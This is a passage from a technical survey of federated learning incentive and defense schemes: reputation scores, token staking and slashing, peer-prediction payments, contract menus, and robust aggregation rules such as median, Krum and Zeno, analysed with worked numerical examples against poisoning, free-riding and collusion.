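In Xu and Lyu's tests, free-riders were removed within five rounds. They were removed this quickly because the reputations are rescaled each round to add up to one. Suppose ten honest participants each score 0.5 and two free-riders score zero. Before rescaling, the total is $0.95 + 0.05 \times 10 \times 0.5 = 1.2$. After dividing by 1.2, a free-rider keeps 79% of its reputation each round instead of 95%, and it falls below a third of its starting value in the fifth round. How long a participant stays in therefore depends on everyone else's scores as well as its own.

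A lower $\lambda$ also speeds up removal, but it makes the reputation more sensitive to chance. If a participant's scores vary independently from round to round, the long-run standard deviation of its reputation is $\sqrt{(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)}$ times that of the scores. The table leaves out the rescaling.

| $\lambda$ | Rounds until removal at a score of zero | Share of the scores' variation that remains |
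|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 58% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 11 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 22 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 110 | 7% |

Averaging scores over many rounds protects an honest participant from a few bad rounds, but it also gives a bad participant more time before its reputation falls. It doesn't help a clinic whose rare-disease data scores low in every round, because averaging evens out chance variation but doesn't correct a consistent scoring error.

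*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) makes participants gain trust slowly and lose it quickly. This also lowers the reputations of honest participants who occasionally have a bad round. Suppose a good round closes 5% of the gap to a perfect reputation of 1, a bad round removes 30% of the current reputation, and an honest participant has a bad round one time in ten. Its reputation will average 0.6.

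### What newer schemes record

While earlier schemes mostly recorded whether updates looked useful, *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) records whether participants are truthful about themselves. Participants report their computing power and add random noise to their updates for privacy, within a range that the server sets. The server predicts the training time from the reported computing power and compares it with the actual time. It also checks whether a participant's contribution score lies far outside the usual range, which it treats as a sign that the participant added the wrong amount of noise.

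Each check gives 1 for a match, 0.5 for a borderline case and 0 for a mismatch. The server multiplies the two results and accumulates the evidence over many rounds. Madabushi and colleagues use subjective logic, as Kang and colleagues do, but in their scheme uncertainty means a borderline check result rather than a poor connection. The payment accounts separately for the usefulness of the update and for speed.

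Shrestha (2026), in *Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems*, adds several measures together instead:

$$T_i = w_A A_i + w_C C_i + w_D D_i + w_U U_i$$

The four measures are the accuracy of the participant's updates, its consistency, the apparent quality of its data and how often it takes part. Each runs from 0 to 1. Trust decays exponentially while a participant is inactive. A participant that improves regains trust according to

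$$T_i \leftarrow T_i + \eta\,(T_{\max}-T_i)\,\delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ measures the recent improvement and $\eta$ sets the speed. With $\eta=0.2$, $\delta_i=0.5$ and a maximum of 1, trust rises from 0.30 to 0.37 and then to 0.43.

Shrestha adds the measures together, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another, which MURIM prevents by multiplying its measures. With equal weights, a participant that joins every round but scores only 0.2 on the other three measures reaches a trust of 0.40, just enough for full admission under Shrestha's suggested settings. Shrestha writes that frequent poor updates should lower trust, but the sum doesn't ensure this. A separate test keeps updates that reduce accuracy out of the model. The framework is theoretical, and Shrestha reports no experiments.

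### Thresholds for entry

The simplest way to use a reputation is to admit only participants above a certain level. Shrestha proposes two cut-offs, which sort participants into three groups. Those with a trust of at least 0.40 can join any round, subject to capacity. Those between 0.25 and 0.40 are on probation and can join at most every second round. Those below 0.25 sit out two rounds and then return on probation. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) also uses three groups, but its cut-offs change during training. They are lenient in early rounds, when varied updates are useful, and stricter as the model settles or when the system has detected recent attacks.

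Madabushi and colleagues tested a range of thresholds with 100 participants, ten of whom lied. When everyone had similar data, every threshold removed all ten liars and no honest participants. With non-IID data, the average results were less clear-cut:

| Data | Threshold | Liars remaining (of 10) | Honest participants removed (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0 |
| MNIST digits | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0 |
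| MNIST digits | 0.08 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| MNIST digits | 0.10 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Census records | 0.10 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Census records | 0.15 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Census records | 0.20 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Census records | 0.30 | 0 | 10.0 |

No threshold on either dataset removed every liar while keeping every honest participant. A threshold of 0.10 was strict for the digits and lenient for the census records, so a setting that works on one task may fail on another. Removing more liars did not reliably improve the model's accuracy. On the census records, accuracy was 56% at a threshold of 0.10, 47% at 0.20 and 59% at 0.30.

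### Chances of selection

A server can also use reputation to decide how often it picks a participant. In *Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare* (2025), the server picks each participant with a probability proportional to its reputation. Participants with low reputations still get an occasional chance to improve their record.

Always picking the participants with the highest reputations would remove that chance. *VARS-FL* (2026) calculates reputation as the average of a participant's last five quality scores, multiplied by $\log(1+p)$, where $p$ is the number of rounds it has joined. A participant with an average of 0.6 over 20 rounds gets about 1.8, while a newcomer with an average of 0.9 over two rounds gets only 1.0. A participant that has never joined a round has a reputation of zero. To let newcomers take part, the server chooses all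 participants at random in the first rounds and afterwards reserves some places for random selection.

Jia and colleagues select computers using a score based 40% on suitable hardware, 30% on reputation, 20% on spare capacity and 10% on connection speed. A computer with a reputation of 0.40 therefore scores 0.135 points less than one with a reputation of 0.85 if they are otherwise equal, and the unreliable computer could make up the difference with somewhat better hardware. Even so, 91.9% of rounds succeeded, compared with 71.8% under random selection and about 83% when selection depended on capability alone. A round counted as successful if it finished in time, the network accepted the result, and accuracy on the public validation set did not fall. These figures come from single runs, but the gap from random selection is large. Giving reputation more than 30% of the score made the results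 worse, which Jia and colleagues attribute to penalising newcomers too heavily.

### Weight in the shared model

Instead of excluding participants, a server can give their updates less weight. Jia and colleagues multiply the usual FedAvg weight by reputation:

$$\text{weight}_k = \frac{n_k\, r_k}{\sum_j n_j\, r_j}$$

If 80 honest participants have a reputation of 0.85 and 20 unreliable ones have 0.40, all with equal amounts of data, the unreliable group's share of the update falls from 20% to about 10.5%. This limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, and an attacker who can send an update of any size could offset the lower weight by sending a larger one. Younesi and colleagues defend partial weighting by arguing that strict exclusion also removes honest participants with temporary faults or unusual data, though they still exclude the least trusted group entirely.

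Some blockchain systems also use reputation to decide who controls the ledger. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-Assisted Federated Learning*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025) use it to weight each participant's update in aggregation, and in place of a token stake when computers compete to add blocks. They report that, under poisoning, accuracy improved by up to 56.12% over conventional blockchain-based federated learning.

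### Permanent removal and poorer copies

RFFL never readmits a participant it has removed, so a wrongful removal is permanent. Xu and Lyu tested it with five honest participants and two, five or ten attackers that mislabelled one digit as another. In almost every case, the honest participants' reputations fell below the threshold and only attackers remained. The honest participants' own models stayed accurate, but only because they continued training alone, which defeats the purpose of federated learning.

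Participants that stay in RFFL receive different copies of the model. If the model has $D$ parameters, participant $i$ can download changes to only some of them:

$$\text{quota}_i = D \times \frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}$$

The server sends each participant a share of the model changes based on its reputation, starting with the largest changes. In a model with a million parameters, a participant with half the highest reputation receives the 500,000 largest changes, minus its own contribution to them, and adds them to its local model. The participant with the highest reputation receives changes for all million parameters. The scheme needs no tokens because the changes themselves are the reward.

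Xu and Lyu tested whether the reward was fair by comparing the accuracy each participant reached by training alone with the accuracy of the model it finally received. With ten participants holding very different amounts of MNIST data, the correlation was 0.98, against 0.77 for FedAvg. A high correlation can come from small differences, and here the average final accuracy was 95% and the highest was 96%, so a typical participant lost very little by having a lower reputation. The gap was much wider when participants held different numbers of digit classes, with an average of 73% and a maximum of 94%. In either case, a less accurate model penalises only participants that want to use it.

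## How are tokens paid out or taken away, and when does that deter an attacker?

Tokens have value outside the training run, so a scheme can use them to reward or penalise even participants that have no use for the model. Whether a penalty deters an attacker depends on how much the attacker would gain, how likely it is to be caught, and how much it would then lose.

### Payment in proportion to contribution

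*FedToken* (Pandey, Nguyen and Popovski, 2022) starts with a fixed budget of tokens. In each round, the server picks participants at random, estimates the Shapley value of each update by adding the updates in a few random orders, and ranks them. It aggregates only the highest-ranked updates, up to the number the budget can pay for (the "quota"). It then divides the tokens either equally or in proportion to the Shapley values.

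In the earlier example, A and B each had a Shapley value of 15 and C had 0. If the quota has room for all three, proportional payment of a 30-token pool gives A and B 15 each and C nothing. Equal payment gives each of them 10, so C earns as much as the others for an update that never helped.

Participants also receive a small allowance for taking part, which the server multiplies by 0.7 each time it excludes their update. After five exclusions in a row, 17% of the allowance remains. This reduces a free-rider's income, but the free-rider can't lose any tokens of its own because it hasn't deposited any.

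Pandey and colleagues tested the scheme on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants holding uneven data, ten of whom trained in each round. Accuracy improved by up to 12.5%, mainly when the server accepted fewer than 80% of the updates it received. These gains came from choosing better updates. The simulated participants trained the same way whatever they earned, so the test provides no evidence that tokens motivate participants. The evidence on poisoning is also weak. Pandey and colleagues report that poisoned updates earned no tokens, but not how many attackers there were or how often the scheme missed one.

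### Contracts for participants of different quality

FedToken measures an update's quality after the participant has trained. A server may prefer to attract participants with good data from the start, although it can't see anyone's data. *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) attracts phones with high-quality data by using contract theory, a branch of economics that deals with agreements in which one side knows more than the other. As *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning* (2023) summarises the model, participants fall into types according to the quality of their local data, the server publishes a menu of contracts, and each participant picks one.

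Suppose a unit of useful contribution costs 1 token to produce for a participant with good data and 2 tokens for a participant with poor data. The server offers two contracts, and the table shows what each participant would have left after its costs.

| Participant | 10 units for 15 tokens | 4 units for 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | 5 | 4 |
| Poor data | −5 | 0 |

Each participant does best by choosing the contract meant for its type (incentive compatibility), and none loses by taking part (individual rationality). Their choices therefore show the server who has good data. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya note that real contract menus can depend on several characteristics, such as data quality, data volume and computing power.

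The menu works only if the server can check that a participant delivered what it promised. A participant that can fake ten units at no cost will take the larger contract and keep all 15 tokens.

Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow*, add a deposit, so each contract specifies a contribution $C_i$, a stake $S_i$ and a reward $R_i$. The participant's payoff is

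$$U_i = R_i\,q_i - \lambda S_i\,(1-q_i) - c(C_i)$$

where $q_i$ runs from 0 for severe violations to 1 for full compliance, $\lambda$ is the share of the stake at risk, and $c(C_i)$ is the cost of the work. To calculate the best contract, Wang and Zhao assume that everyone complies and consider a single participant. This removes the incentive-compatibility condition, which was the reason for offering a menu.

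In their simulation, 15 of the 100 participants were malicious. In the first five rounds the attackers faked high contributions, and the system caught none of them and paid them more than the honest participants. After they switched to contributing nothing, the system identified 12 of the 15 by the eighth round. Over 90 rounds, the 85 honest participants together earned 8.38 times as much as the 15 attackers, but each honest participant earned only about 1.5 times as much as each attacker.

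### Payment without ground truth

Both approaches need some way to measure contributions, usually a test set. Peer prediction avoids the need for a test set by paying each participant according to how its reports relate to those of its peers. *Reward-Based 1-bit Compressed Federated Distillation on Blockchain* (Witt, Zafar and colleagues, 2021) describes an early blockchain version. Participants use their trained models to label a public set of unlabelled examples, and a smart contract takes a majority vote on each label and pays participants for consistency with their peers. Labels take up far less space than model parameters, so the contract can run both the vote and the payments on the blockchain.

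Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, used a related method called correlated agreement. For every pair of possible answers $a$ and $b$, the server calculates how much more often two participants give them together than chance would predict:

$$\Delta(a,b) = P(Z_1=a,\,Z_2=b) - P(Z_1=a)\,P(Z_2=b)$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the two participants' answers to the same question. The server pays for combinations with a positive $\Delta$. The questions don't have to be about labels. *Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) treats each model parameter as a question and its trained value as the answer.

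A serious weakness of correlated agreement is that it can reward a participant for reporting the opposite of every correct answer. Suppose one participant answers six yes-or-no questions correctly with 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and another knows the answers but inverts each one. The answers 0 and 1 now occur together more often than chance predicts, so the server pays for that combination. The inverting participant earns 0.5 per question on average, the same as an honest one.

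*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, published in May 2026, replaces the calculated table with a simpler rule. The server picks a question that both participants answered and pays one point if their answers match. It then takes one answer from each participant to two different questions and subtracts a point if those match:

$$\text{payment} = \mathbf{1}[r_1^{k} = r_2^{k}] - \mathbf{1}[r_1^{p} = r_2^{q}], \qquad p \neq q$$

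where $r_1^k$ is the first participant's answer to question $k$. The subtraction removes the reward for lazy agreement. Two participants that always answer "plus" match both times and earn nothing. In the example with six questions, the inverted answers never match on the same question and match half the time on different ones, for an average payment of −0.5.

The method (KFCA) has two versions. In one, participants label a shared set of examples. In the other, the answer to each question is the sign of the participant's update to one parameter, so the server needs no examples. Both versions can compare a few peers at a time, and the computation grows linearly with the number of participants. Correlated agreement estimates its table from every pair of participants, so its computation grows with the square of that number.

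The guarantee assumes that participants care only about their expected payment and the cost of effort, that they either make the effort or don't, and that their errors are independent given the right answer. It also assumes that when one participant arrives at an answer, another becomes more likely to arrive at the same answer and less likely to arrive at any other, which the paper calls the categorical-world condition. With two possible answers, this condition requires only that each participant be right more than half the time.

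If both answers are equally likely, honest participants are wrong with probability $e$, and a share $m$ of participants invert their answers, an honest participant's expected payment per question is

$$E = (1-2m)\left[\tfrac12 - 2e(1-e)\right]$$

With an error rate of 20%, an honest participant's expected payment is 0.18 when nobody cheats, 0.072 when 30% of participants cheat and zero when half do. At 30%, a cheat's expected payment is −0.072. Honest reporting therefore pays better as long as fewer than half of the participants cheat. When there are more than two possible answers, the number of attackers KFCA can tolerate depends on the kinds of errors participants make.

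The tests support the ranking of rewards. On MNIST, KFCA came closer to exact Shapley values on average than correlated agreement did, and it ran orders of magnitude faster. In a factory inspection system with five participants and 672 images of circuit-board components, it paid less to the one participant with poor data. The largest test fine-tuned language models on general text, finance, medicine and code. Participants sent updates only for adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to the model. The signs met the categorical-world condition in all ten rounds. Free-riders earned roughly nothing, and participants that reversed their signs earned strongly negative rewards.

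The assumption of independent errors is hard to satisfy here, because every participant starts each round from the same model and may inherit the same mistakes. The sign version also uses only the direction of each change. If the server aggregates the full updates, an attacker could keep the signs and alter the sizes without affecting its reward. A negative reward takes no tokens from an attacker unless it has deposited some beforehand.

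### What triggers slashing

Shrestha's scheme allows occasional failures before it takes any of a participant's stake. Each participant deposits a small stake when it registers and gets a strike for each update that fails the screening. After a set number of strikes within a set number of rounds, the smart contract confiscates part of the stake, suspends the participant and temporarily caps its trust score. Only accepted updates earn a payment.

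*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) describes a much harsher rule. Each update must come with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation satisfies certain conditions without revealing the data behind it. A failed proof halves the participant's stake, while an accepted update increases it by 5%. If that growth compounds, a participant needs about 14 accepted updates to recover from one failure. The stake also sets the update's weight in the shared model. In a test on MNIST with hostile and lazy participants, the model reached 97% accuracy, compared with 91% when all updates had equal weight.

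*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) slashes stake only for faults that the system can prove. The penalty is 30% of the stake for an invalid proof about the sum of the updates, and 10% for a failure that stops a round from finishing. An update that differs a lot from the others only lowers a multiplier on the participant's reward, which stays between 0.8 and 1.2. This spares honest participants with unusual data from slashing, but it also limits which attacks the stake can deter, since a poisoner that trains correctly on false labels may commit no provable fault.

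The validators who check updates can cheat too. In *DICE* (2026), they could collude to trigger disputes, prolong a round and collect extra rewards. For each invalid submission, the system destroys some of their tokens, an amount set to exceed what the group could gain by colluding.

### Votes backed by stakes

The most detailed test of slashing against poisoning comes from Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, which they revised in 2024. In each round, the system randomly selects some participants as proposers, who train the model, and others as voters. It averages the proposers' models, and each voter tests the result on its own private data. If $s_k^t$ is voter $k$'s score in round $t$, its vote is

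$$v_k^t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_k^t \ge (1-\epsilon)\,s_k^{t-1} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Dong and colleagues set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.05, so a voter that measured a score of 0.90 in the last round accepts any score of at least 0.855. The tolerance allows for ordinary fluctuations in training, but it also permits gradual damage. Five successive drops of 4.9% would each pass and together lower the score from 0.90 to 0.70. The new model takes effect if more than half of the voters accept it. In a tie, the system keeps the old model.

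Proposers and voters stake tokens separately. If voters reject the new model, every proposer in that round loses its stake to a pool. If they accept it, the proposers keep their stakes and divide the pool among themselves. For example, if voters reject a model from five proposers that staked 8 tokens each, 40 tokens go into the pool, and the next five successful proposers receive 8 each. A participant that can no longer cover a stake leaves the system permanently.

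Voters in the minority lose their stakes to those in the majority. If five voters each stake 8 tokens and four accept a model, the dissenter loses 8 tokens and the others gain 2 each.

No new tokens enter the system. With 50 participants and 64 tokens each, the total stays at 3,200, and all rewards come from other participants' penalties. If voters accept every model, the proposers, who do all the training, earn nothing. A real system would need outside money to pay for honest work.

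In the main experiments, the 50 participants predicted whether borrowers would default on loans. In each round, five trained and the other 45 voted. The attackers trained on wrong labels but kept their models close to the previous shared one. A second task was to detect ten diseases in 60,000 chest X-rays, which differed from one participant to another. The loan figures below are accuracies, and the X-ray figures measure how well the model ranks patients with a disease above those without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

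| Malicious share | Loans, FedAvg | Loans, with stakes | X-rays, FedAvg | X-rays, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

Without attackers, FedAvg scored 0.975 on the loans and 0.695 on the X-rays. The scheme therefore prevented most of the damage even with 40% malicious participants. With 10%, the scheme made almost no difference, because averaging alone already limited the attack's effect.

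It is less clear that the tokens were responsible. The vote discards a damaged model immediately, whereas slashing removes attackers only after repeated losses. Dong and colleagues didn't test voting without stakes, but they found that final accuracy hardly depended on the size of the stake. The attackers could not give up when they lost tokens, as in Commey and colleagues' experiment, so the results provide little evidence about deterrence.

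The baselines include no robust aggregation rule, so the comparison can't show whether taking the median of the updates would have worked as well without tokens. FLock.io, a company that builds such systems, partly funded the work, and one of the authors works there.

Dong and colleagues also measured how long participants lasted. When there were few attackers, voters accepted the new models until about round 32, when the first slashing took place. Larger stakes removed attackers sooner. But when there were many attackers, larger stakes also removed honest proposers sooner, because they lose their tokens whenever a round they share with an attacker is rejected.

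### Does dishonest voting ever pay?

In these experiments, malicious participants sent bad updates but voted honestly. Dong and colleagues justify this with a theorem, according to which a rational attacker should never vote dishonestly. Let $r$ be the share of voters who are malicious and $\gamma$ the stake for voting. If $r$ is below one half, each malicious voter loses $\gamma$. If it is above one half, they share the honest voters' stakes and gain $\gamma(1-r)/r$ each. The proof averages over all values of $r$ from 0 to 1:

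$$\int_0^{0.5} -\gamma\,dr + \int_{0.5}^{1} \frac{1-r}{r}\,\gamma\,dr = (\ln 2 - 1)\,\gamma \approx -0.31\,\gamma$$

The integral is correct, but it assumes that a group of voters with no attackers is as likely as one made up entirely of attackers. Elsewhere the paper assumes that fewer than half of all participants are malicious. The share of malicious voters then depends on the makeup of the population and the number of voters drawn, and it is usually close to the share of malicious participants.

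A minority of the population can still control a small jury. If 40% of a large population is malicious and the system draws five voters at random, the chance that at least three are malicious is

$$10(0.4)^3(0.6)^2 + 5(0.4)^4(0.6) + (0.4)^5 = 0.317$$

| Malicious share of the population | 5 voters | 11 voters | 21 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 7.8% | 2.6% |
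| 40% | 31.7% | 24.7% | 17.4% |

Over ten rounds with five voters each and 40% malicious participants, attackers would almost certainly control at least one jury. The experiments could not reveal this problem because at most 20 of the 50 participants were malicious, and they would have needed 23 of the 45 votes for a majority. In a separate test with dishonest voters and honest proposers, the dishonest voters ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds, which was inevitable because they could never win a vote.

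If 40% of the population is malicious and the attackers on a five-member jury always vote dishonestly, each attacker loses an average of 0.21 of a stake per vote. The theorem's conclusion therefore happens to hold for attackers who vote without knowing how many allies they have. But colluding attackers can count their seats before voting. If they vote dishonestly only when they hold a majority, they never lose a stake, and each gains an average of 0.27 of a stake per vote. Dong and colleagues argue that a colluding group behaves like a single malicious voter, but they omit the proof.

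The calculation also counts only tokens in a malicious participant's payoff, even though the paper defines malicious participants as those that want to lower the model's performance. On the same five-member jury, an attacker who always votes dishonestly is on the winning side 52% of the time. The attacker gains overall if a successful act of sabotage is worth more than about 0.4 of a stake to them, which is just over 3 tokens for a stake of 8.

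### When a penalty deters

Suppose an attack brings a gain $G$ that the attacker keeps even if the scheme catches it. The scheme catches it with probability $p$, confiscates a stake $S$ and expels it, which costs it future income worth $F$. Compared with honest participation, the attack has an expected value of $G - p(S+F)$, so the penalty deters a rational attacker when

$$G < p\,(S+F)$$

For example, a participant might stake 64 tokens and earn 4 tokens per round after costs. If it values each round's income 10% less than the previous round's, the income it would lose from the next round onwards is worth $4 \times 0.9/0.1 = 36$ tokens, so it has 100 tokens at risk in total. A scheme that catches half of all attacks would then deter those worth less than 50 tokens, while one that catches 5% would deter only those worth less than 5. The 36 tokens count only if the participant can't return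 under another name.

The penalty can be slightly smaller if detection also reverses the attacker's gain, for example when the server withholds payment for a rejected update. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), which applies stakes to false records in supply chains, compares this case with the one in which the attacker keeps its gain, and recommends designing for the second. The table gives the total penalty needed as a multiple of the gain.

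| Chance of detection | Attacker keeps the gain | Detection reverses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 5% | 20 | 19 |

Small attacks are harder to deter because they are harder to find. *ReplayAudit* (2026) calculates the penalty needed to deter cheating in outsourced fine-tuning of language models, where an auditor checks 10 of 200 records at random. The penalty must be at least 1.45 times the gain from cheating if the attacker has altered ten records, and 19 times the gain if the attacker has altered only one. These figures come from a model of a single attack, and the experiments did not measure whether penalties changed anyone's behaviour.

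*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) considers a cheat that can repeat an audit privately and present only an attempt it passed. Deterring such a cheat takes a much larger penalty. If each attempt has a 10% chance of detection, five independent attempts reduce the overall chance to 0.001%, and the penalty must be 99,999 times the gain.

Honest participants sometimes fail checks as well, which weakens the penalty's effect. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, derives a more general condition for networks that pay people to provide services such as storage or wireless coverage. If an honest participant fails with probability $f$, cheating adds only $p-f$ to its risk, so the condition becomes

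$$G \le (p-f)\,(S+F)$$

In the example above, a 10% failure rate for honest participants lowers the largest deterred gain from 50 tokens to 40. Honest participants also regularly lose tokens at that rate, and a larger stake increases their losses. The condition must hold for the most profitable attack available at any time, so a penalty that is adequate on average may still fail when cheating is unusually profitable.

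If cheating doesn't make a participant more likely to fail, $p-f$ is zero or negative. Qazi proves that no stake can then deter the attack if penalties depend only on whether a participant passes or fails. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged is one such attack. The voters in Dong and colleagues' system would see the same scores as for an honest model, so the attacker would keep its tokens whatever the size of its stake.

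### Attackers with outside income

In the example with 100 tokens at risk, suppose a competitor offers a participant the equivalent of 500 tokens to damage the model. Even if the scheme is certain to catch the attack, the participant loses 100 tokens and still makes a net gain of 400, so better detection can't make the attack unprofitable.

Proofs that honesty pays often leave out saboteurs, who might accept a lower payment in order to carry out an attack. *SettleFL* (2026), a system for settling federated learning rewards on open blockchains, models each player's payoff as its reward minus penalties and costs. Under those assumptions, honest behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to cheat. KFCA's guarantee likewise compares payments and effort.

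A designer can include outside gains if they are limited and take a known form. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study firms that want a good model for themselves and worse models for their rivals. In the simplest version, each firm tries to estimate an unknown average $\mu$, and firm $i$'s payoff is

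$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\|\theta_j-\mu\|^2 - \lambda_i\,\|\theta_i-\mu\|^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is its own final estimate, $N$ is the number of firms and $\lambda_i$ measures how much it cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' errors. Firms can add noise to what they send and subtract the effect of their own noise from the result they receive. Dorner and colleagues show that rational firms often distort their reports so strongly that collaboration becomes useless.

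One proposed way to deter cheating is a set of payments between firms, based on how far each firm's report differs from the others'. The expected payments cancel out when everyone is honest, so penalties needn't discourage firms from joining. For the simple averaging problem, another proposal avoids money by having the server send a noisier answer to a firm it suspects of cheating. In tests on handwriting and Twitter data, the payments made honesty worthwhile for models more complex than the theory covers.

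This works because the designer includes the benefit of harming a rival when balancing the payoffs. But in an open network, the designer rarely knows who might pay for an attack or how much. The designer could require a deposit larger than any plausible bribe, but few phone owners or clinics could afford it, while a wealthy attacker could.

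## How do these schemes compare with robust aggregation?

If a server can't make an attack unprofitable, it can still try to limit the damage. Robust aggregation does this by changing how the server combines updates. It needs no deposits or payments, and most of its rules keep no record of past behaviour.

### One bad number among five

Suppose five participants send the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −10 for one parameter. The mean is −1.2, so a single attacker has reversed the direction of training. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every weighted sum of the updates has this weakness, as long as no weight is zero. If participant $n$ knows the other updates $V_i$ and the weights $\lambda_i$, it can force any result $U$ by sending

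$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\right)$$

With weights of one fifth and a target of −1.2, the formula gives −10.

A reputation-weighted mean is also a weighted sum. If all five participants start with equal reputations, it gives the same −1.2, so reputation alone does not stop the first attack. Under the beta reputation rule of Jia and colleagues, one failure would lower the attacker's reputation to 0.33, and one success would raise the others' to 0.67. The same five values would then give −0.19 in the second round and 0.19 in the third. But the attacker could bring the second-round result back to −1.2 by sending −19.3 instead of −10.

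The median of the five values is 1.0. A server takes the median of each parameter separately, and if fewer than half of the participants are attackers, the result always lies between the lowest and highest honest values. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest, so dropping −10 and 1.1 here gives 0.97. The server must drop at least as many values from each end as there are attackers.

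Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. With $n$ participants and at most $f$ attackers, it scores each update by its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and returns the update with the lowest score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{i\to j}\|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

The notation $i\to j$ means that $V_j$ is one of those neighbours. In the example, each update has two such neighbours. The two values of 1.0 score 0.01, the values 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and −10 scores about 240, so Krum returns 1.0. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. In the example, the four lowest-scoring updates also average 1.0.

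Krum ignores distant updates when scoring each update because one attacker could otherwise send an extreme update to get another attacker's update selected. Suppose three honest participants send 1, one attacker sends −20 and another sends −4.25, which is the mean of all five. The value −4.25 has the smallest total squared distance to the others, so a rule that counted every distance would select it.

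FoolsGold defends against Sybil attacks by giving less weight to participants whose updates resemble each other over time. It assumes that one actor's false identities pursue the same goal and therefore send unusually similar updates, while honest updates vary more. This assumption fails in the example, where the honest values are the similar ones.

Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta introduced in 2018, tests each update on a few examples that the server holds. An update's score is how much it lowers the loss, minus a penalty for its size, and Zeno averages the best-scoring updates. Incentive schemes use similar held-out tests to score contributions, but they also turn the scores into reputations or payments.

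| Rule | Result for the five values | Attackers it can tolerate | Assumption about honest updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.0 | Fewer than half | They lie close together |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | As many as it drops from each end | They lie close together |
| Krum | 1.0 | Fewer than $(n-2)/2$ | They vary little around the true update |
| Multi-Krum | 1.0 | Fewer than half | They lie close together |
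| FoolsGold | Suspects the four honest values | No fixed limit | They vary more than the attackers' updates |
| Zeno | 1.0 | All but one, if the server excludes enough updates | They lower the loss on the server's examples |

### The spread of honest updates

The original proof for Krum assumes that honest participants draw their data from the same distribution, and that the standard deviation of an honest update is small compared with the length of the true update. For 20 participants and six attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' formula limits the standard deviation to about 7% of that length. Krum may still work above this limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Larger training batches reduce random variation between updates, but not the differences caused by non-IID data.

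Multi-Krum had no such proof until February 2026, although practitioners generally preferred it to Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure the robustness of a rule $F$ by its largest possible squared error relative to the variance of the honest updates:

$$\kappa^\star = \sup \frac{\|F - m\|^2}{v}$$

Here $F$ is the rule's output, $m$ is the average of the honest updates, and $v$ is their variance, or average squared distance from $m$. The maximum is taken over every possible set of updates and every choice of who is honest. Bareilles and colleagues show that no rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. With 20 participants and six attackers, that minimum is 0.75, while their bounds for Multi-Krum, when it averages 14 updates, put its coefficient between 3 and 7.8. With nine attackers, the minimum for any rule rises to 4.5.

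An attacker can do more damage without standing out when honest updates vary more. Suppose four honest participants send 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.0, which average 1.0, and an attacker copies the 0.0. The plain mean falls to 0.8, and the three robust rules end up even further from 1.0. The trimmed mean falls to 0.67 and the median to 0.5. Krum selects 0.0, because the two identical values are each other's nearest neighbours, so the parameter doesn't move.

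### The early case for reputation

Xu and Lyu tested RFFL, their scheme based on cosine similarity to the aggregate, against four robust rules on MNIST. One of these, SignSGD, uses only the sign of each change. The tests had ten honest participants and either two or 11 attackers, so attackers made up 17% or 52% of all participants. Xu and Lyu give these figures as 20% and 110% because they count attackers relative to the number of honest participants.

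The attackers labelled images of 1 as 7, multiplied their updates by −100, or replaced values with their reciprocals. Free-riders sent random numbers between −1 and 1. The table gives test accuracy in per cent when all participants held similar data. Ranges show differences between honest participants. For false labels, the table gives the highest accuracy any participant reached.

| Attack | Attackers | FedAvg | Multi-Krum | FoolsGold | SignSGD | Median | RFFL |
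|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 2 | 96.8 | 95.6 | 9.8 | 9.1 | 0.3 | 93.4 |
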